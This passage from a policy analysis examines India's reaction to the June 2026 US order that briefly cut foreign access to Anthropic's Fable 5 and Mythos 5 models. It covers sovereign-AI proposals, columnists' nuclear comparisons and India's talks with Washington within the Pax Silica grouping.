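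Some Indians objected to the hierarchy after India had entered it. Rami Niranjan Desai of the India Foundation, a New Delhi think tank, warned that Pax Silica could become an "architecture of control" with ranking built in. ThePrint's opinion piece *Joining Pax Silica is not all positives for India* (2026) argued that India must guard its strategic autonomy and that India's presence helped keep the alliance from looking like an elite club. Among officials, Krishnan welcomed the invitation in January but also said that India should avoid being locked in to one supplier of AI chips, according to New Kerala's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica*.

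But neither writer had much to warn against, because Pax Silica had required very little of India. India had not been asked to accept quotas, inspect its data centres for Washington or stop a particular sale to Russia. Its willingness to join is good evidence that it does not reject selective groups, but much weaker evidence of what it would accept to stay in one.

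## The June 2026 cut-off of Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, less than four months after India joined Pax Silica, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, so Indian users lost access overnight. The department withdrew the order on 30 June. Indians were now reacting to an actual loss, unlike in 2025, when they had argued about chip caps that never took effect.

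### Eighteen days

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes Fable as a version of Mythos with more guardrails and safety filters, designed for general use. Anthropic offers Mythos only to selected organisations because a model that is very good at finding software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the order at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The economist Alicia García Herrero and Soumitra Dutta of the Portulans Institute wrote in ThePrint's *India’s best defence against an AI cut-off is a coalition* (2026) that Washington gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The company withdrew both models worldwide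 rather than build nationality checks in so little time. Its older Claude models kept working, and Indian users could still use other suppliers.

US officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, asking the model to read code and fix the flaws in it, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) appeared. Most of the public detail therefore comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the order look disproportionate. However, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed that the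 Commerce Department sent the letter.

Washington relaxed the order in two steps. In a letter dated 26 June, it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. Bove said these were more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that neither model needed an export licence any longer, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available again the next day.

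Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its most advanced models for testing before release. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was also affected, because Washington had asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### Founders, investors and a ruling-party MP

The order came at an awkward time for India. India accounted for 5.8 percent of Claude.ai use, second only to the United States, according to The Wire. On 11 June, the day before the order, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest exporter of software services, had announced a partnership to train 50,000 employees on Claude. Indian payment companies such as Razorpay had been pressing since April for early access to Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems (Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026)).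 In early June, NDTV Profit had reported that India was one of a few countries with access to a preview version, though Anthropic had not mentioned India when it announced an expansion of the programme.

Within a day, Tejasvi Surya, a member of Parliament from the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party, said that a country of India's "civilisational weight" had no alternative to building sovereign AI, meaning AI under its own control (Prokerala, *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI*, 2026).

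Mohandas Pai, a technology investor and former chief financial officer of the IT company Infosys, proposed the most money. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* reported that he wanted a sovereign AI fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year and a credit guarantee of 2 trillion rupees to finance cloud infrastructure, hardware and chip development. Each year's 500 billion rupees would be nearly five times the IndiaAI Mission's entire multi-year budget, so The Next Web understated the increase when it calculated that the fund would quadruple India's annual AI spending.

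Pai's fund would have left India dependent on American export policy because, as García Herrero and Dutta pointed out, India imports every GPU it uses. If chips cost $80,000 to $100,000 each, as the import figures from Yotta's chief executive imply, $5 billion a year would buy 50,000 to 62,500 of them. If they were B200s, one year's purchases would have been more than twice the ordinary cap that the AI Diffusion Rule set for three years. If India trained its own frontier models, it would be safer from an order like the one in June but much more exposed to a return of the chip caps.

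Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, suggested that India take the cheaper route of using smaller and open-source models, including Chinese ones, which Washington cannot switch off once Indian companies are running them on their own machines. He said that "globalization is dead". Pratyush Kumar, chief executive of Sarvam AI, warned against confusing access to AI with owning it, according to Business Today (2026). In the same post he promoted the work of Sarvam, which sells Indian models and so stood to gain from his argument.

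Others doubted that India needed its own frontier model. Hemant Mohapatra of the investment firm Lightspeed Venture Partners told reporters that talent and access to computing power mattered more than capital. Outlook Business listed Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran of the Tata group among those who thought India should concentrate on applications. In 2024, according to Business Today, Nilekani made his best-known remark on the subject, that India should be the world's "use-case capital" and not build "one more LLM". After the cut-off, his critics used the remark against him on social media.

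### The columnists and Pokhran

Comparisons with India's nuclear past were scarce in 2025 but more common in June 2026. The columnist Jay Vinayak Ojha recalled India's isolation after the 1974 test at Pokhran, and Subimal Bhattacharjee wrote about the cut-off in terms of technology denial.

Amit Kapoor and Sheen Zutshi of the Institute for Competitiveness, an Indian research body, used the same history more cautiously in the Economic Times. They wrote that earlier denial had changed India's path but not its destination, and that India had built its nuclear programme over decades without counting on foreign help. But they argued that AI was different, because a nuclear programme depends on physical capabilities and gives a country what it needs once it reaches a threshold, while frontier AI keeps moving, so a country that catches up can fall behind again within months. They did not blame Washington,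 and thought it fair that foreign customers came second in American decisions. They wanted an "AI continuity doctrine" and conditions that would produce ten companies like Sarvam instead of one national champion.

García Herrero and Dutta compared the dependence to the world's reliance on the dollar, and thought an Indian frontier laboratory would cost too much. They recommended a coalition with chips from Taiwan and South Korea, energy from the Gulf, research from Europe, and data and talent from India. Yadav (2026), in *The fable lesson*, also rejected going it alone and wanted India to use the size of its market as leverage, arguing that no global AI company could ignore it. That leverage did little in June. Although India was its second-largest market, Anthropic complied the same evening because the order came from its own government.

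### What Krishnan was promised

The Indian government first turned to domestic policy. On 15 June, Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* cited an Economic Times report that the government had asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy. The findings would lead either to a larger IndiaAI Mission or to a new programme. Three days later, Abhay Karandikar, a member of NITI Aayog, said the shutdown reinforced the case for self-reliance but admitted that India lagged in hardware, Outlook Business reported.

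MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, raised the matter in Washington, where he led India's delegation to the second Pax Silica summit. On 24 June he and K. Nagraj Naidu of the external affairs ministry met Jacob Helberg, who runs the grouping. The next day Krishnan said India had wanted to know how the United States could be a reliable source of technology, because "we can't have abrupt cutoffs" (The Tribune, *US says in talks with India on Anthropic Fable model rollout*). He told the South China Morning Post that the Americans had mentioned that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off", which he took as an assurance (Seth (2026), *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*).

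The headlines overstated that assurance, which is publicly known only from Krishnan's account. Helberg spoke to the news agency ANI at the same summit, but he promised only a "gradual, measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models and said the talks were too sensitive to discuss.

The phrase "once it is provided" also leaves Washington free to withhold a new model from the start, and Krishnan reported in Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off* that the Americans were considering a review of models before release. He had also been told that access would not be a problem for "trusted partners". A day later, the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for its trusted partners, all of which were organisations based in the United States.

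Despite the promise, Krishnan said that India needed three or four dependable suppliers for each important technology. In early July, Gupta (2026) reported in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* that MeitY was testing critical government software with other AI models. Krishnan rated these models at 60 to 70 percent of Mythos's ability but did not explain how he had measured it. India was still trying to join Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shares Mythos with selected organisations.

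Gupta blamed India's lack of Mythos 5 on export restrictions that Washington had kept in place. But Lutnick's letter had removed the licence requirement for both models, so India still lacked access because of the programme's membership. Washington may have influenced that membership informally, and Gupta said Washington had yet to expand the programme.

### How the reaction differed from early 2025

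India reacted much more loudly in June 2026 than in January 2025. OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026) lists 20 articles from 25 and 26 June about the Washington talks alone, 19 of them from Indian outlets. Several repeat the same ANI interviews, so there are fewer than 20 independent reports. There is no matching count for January 2025, but the main news then was an unnamed official's statement that the government was evaluating the rule's impact.

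More people also spoke under their own names than in 2025. That year one trade-association president made most of the industry's public comments, and the companies with the largest chip orders said almost nothing. In 2026 founders, investors and a ruling-party MP spoke up within days, and Krishnan described India's request to reporters while still in Washington. The government's tone had changed much less, and Krishnan and Karandikar talked about reliability and self-reliance without accusing the United States of discrimination.

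Nuclear history was more prominent, but only among columnists. Surya, Pai, Vembu and the officials did not mention Pokhran in their reported remarks. Three of the five columns above mention past denial, compared with two of the nine commentaries on the AI Diffusion Rule, but these samples are too small to measure a trend. Kapoor and Zutshi spent more words on the limits of the comparison than on the comparison itself.

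The biggest change was in what Indians demanded. In 2025 they had mainly wanted a larger cap, easier approval for companies, or the same access as Britain and Japan. In 2026 they wanted access that Washington could not suddenly withdraw, and public money for domestic alternatives.

Some still wanted India to have a better rank. In July Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India should ask for "allied-tier treatment" or at least a transparent framework for trusted partners. Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of the consultancy AI&Beyond, wanted published, tier-based eligibility similar to technology partnerships within the Quad, because case-by-case approval could turn AI access into a bargaining tool. In May, before the cut-off, Rudra Chaudhuri of Carnegie India had proposed an India–US "trusted corridor" for frontier AI (Chaudhuri (2026), in *Securing Access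 to Frontier AI*).

### Why it was louder

Speed is probably the best explanation. In 2025 exporters had 120 days before they had to comply with the caps, so India had time to seek changes before any chip sales were blocked. In June 2026 it had no time to negotiate. García Herrero and Dutta similarly argued that chip controls take months to hurt, which gives supply chains time to adjust, while a ban on using a model works immediately.

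The number of people affected also matters, because few Indian companies buy chips in large quantities but many people use AI models directly. Yadav cites a report that 41 percent of Indian workers use AI almost every day, compared with 19 percent of Americans. Most of these Indian workers were not using the newly released Fable 5, but they could easily imagine losing the tool they did use. Few people could picture what a limit of 790 million TPP would mean for them.

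India's rank cannot explain why it reacted more loudly to the cut-off than to the AI Diffusion Rule. Washington placed India below 18 other countries under the rule, whereas in June 2026 it treated Indians the same as Britons and Japanese, so people who mainly objected to India's rank had less to complain about. But Indian officials had presented Pax Silica membership as a sign of trust, so being treated like every other foreign country may have been disappointing.

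Some of the difference is unrelated to the order, because AI was more important to Indian businesses in 2026 than it had been 17 months earlier, and companies such as Sarvam now had models to offer as an alternative.

Krishnan's openness about the 2026 talks also casts some doubt on the idea that the government stayed silent in 2025 to protect its talks with Washington. In 2026 it held talks and discussed them with reporters the next day. A simpler reason for part of the earlier silence is that nobody in India had lost anything yet.

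The June order was brief but may have lasting effects on companies. Gupta reported that Indian firms were looking more seriously at open-weight models such as the Chinese GLM-5.2 and Qwen. Firms that switch are unlikely to return quickly, because they would have to repeat their performance tests, staff training and regulatory certification.
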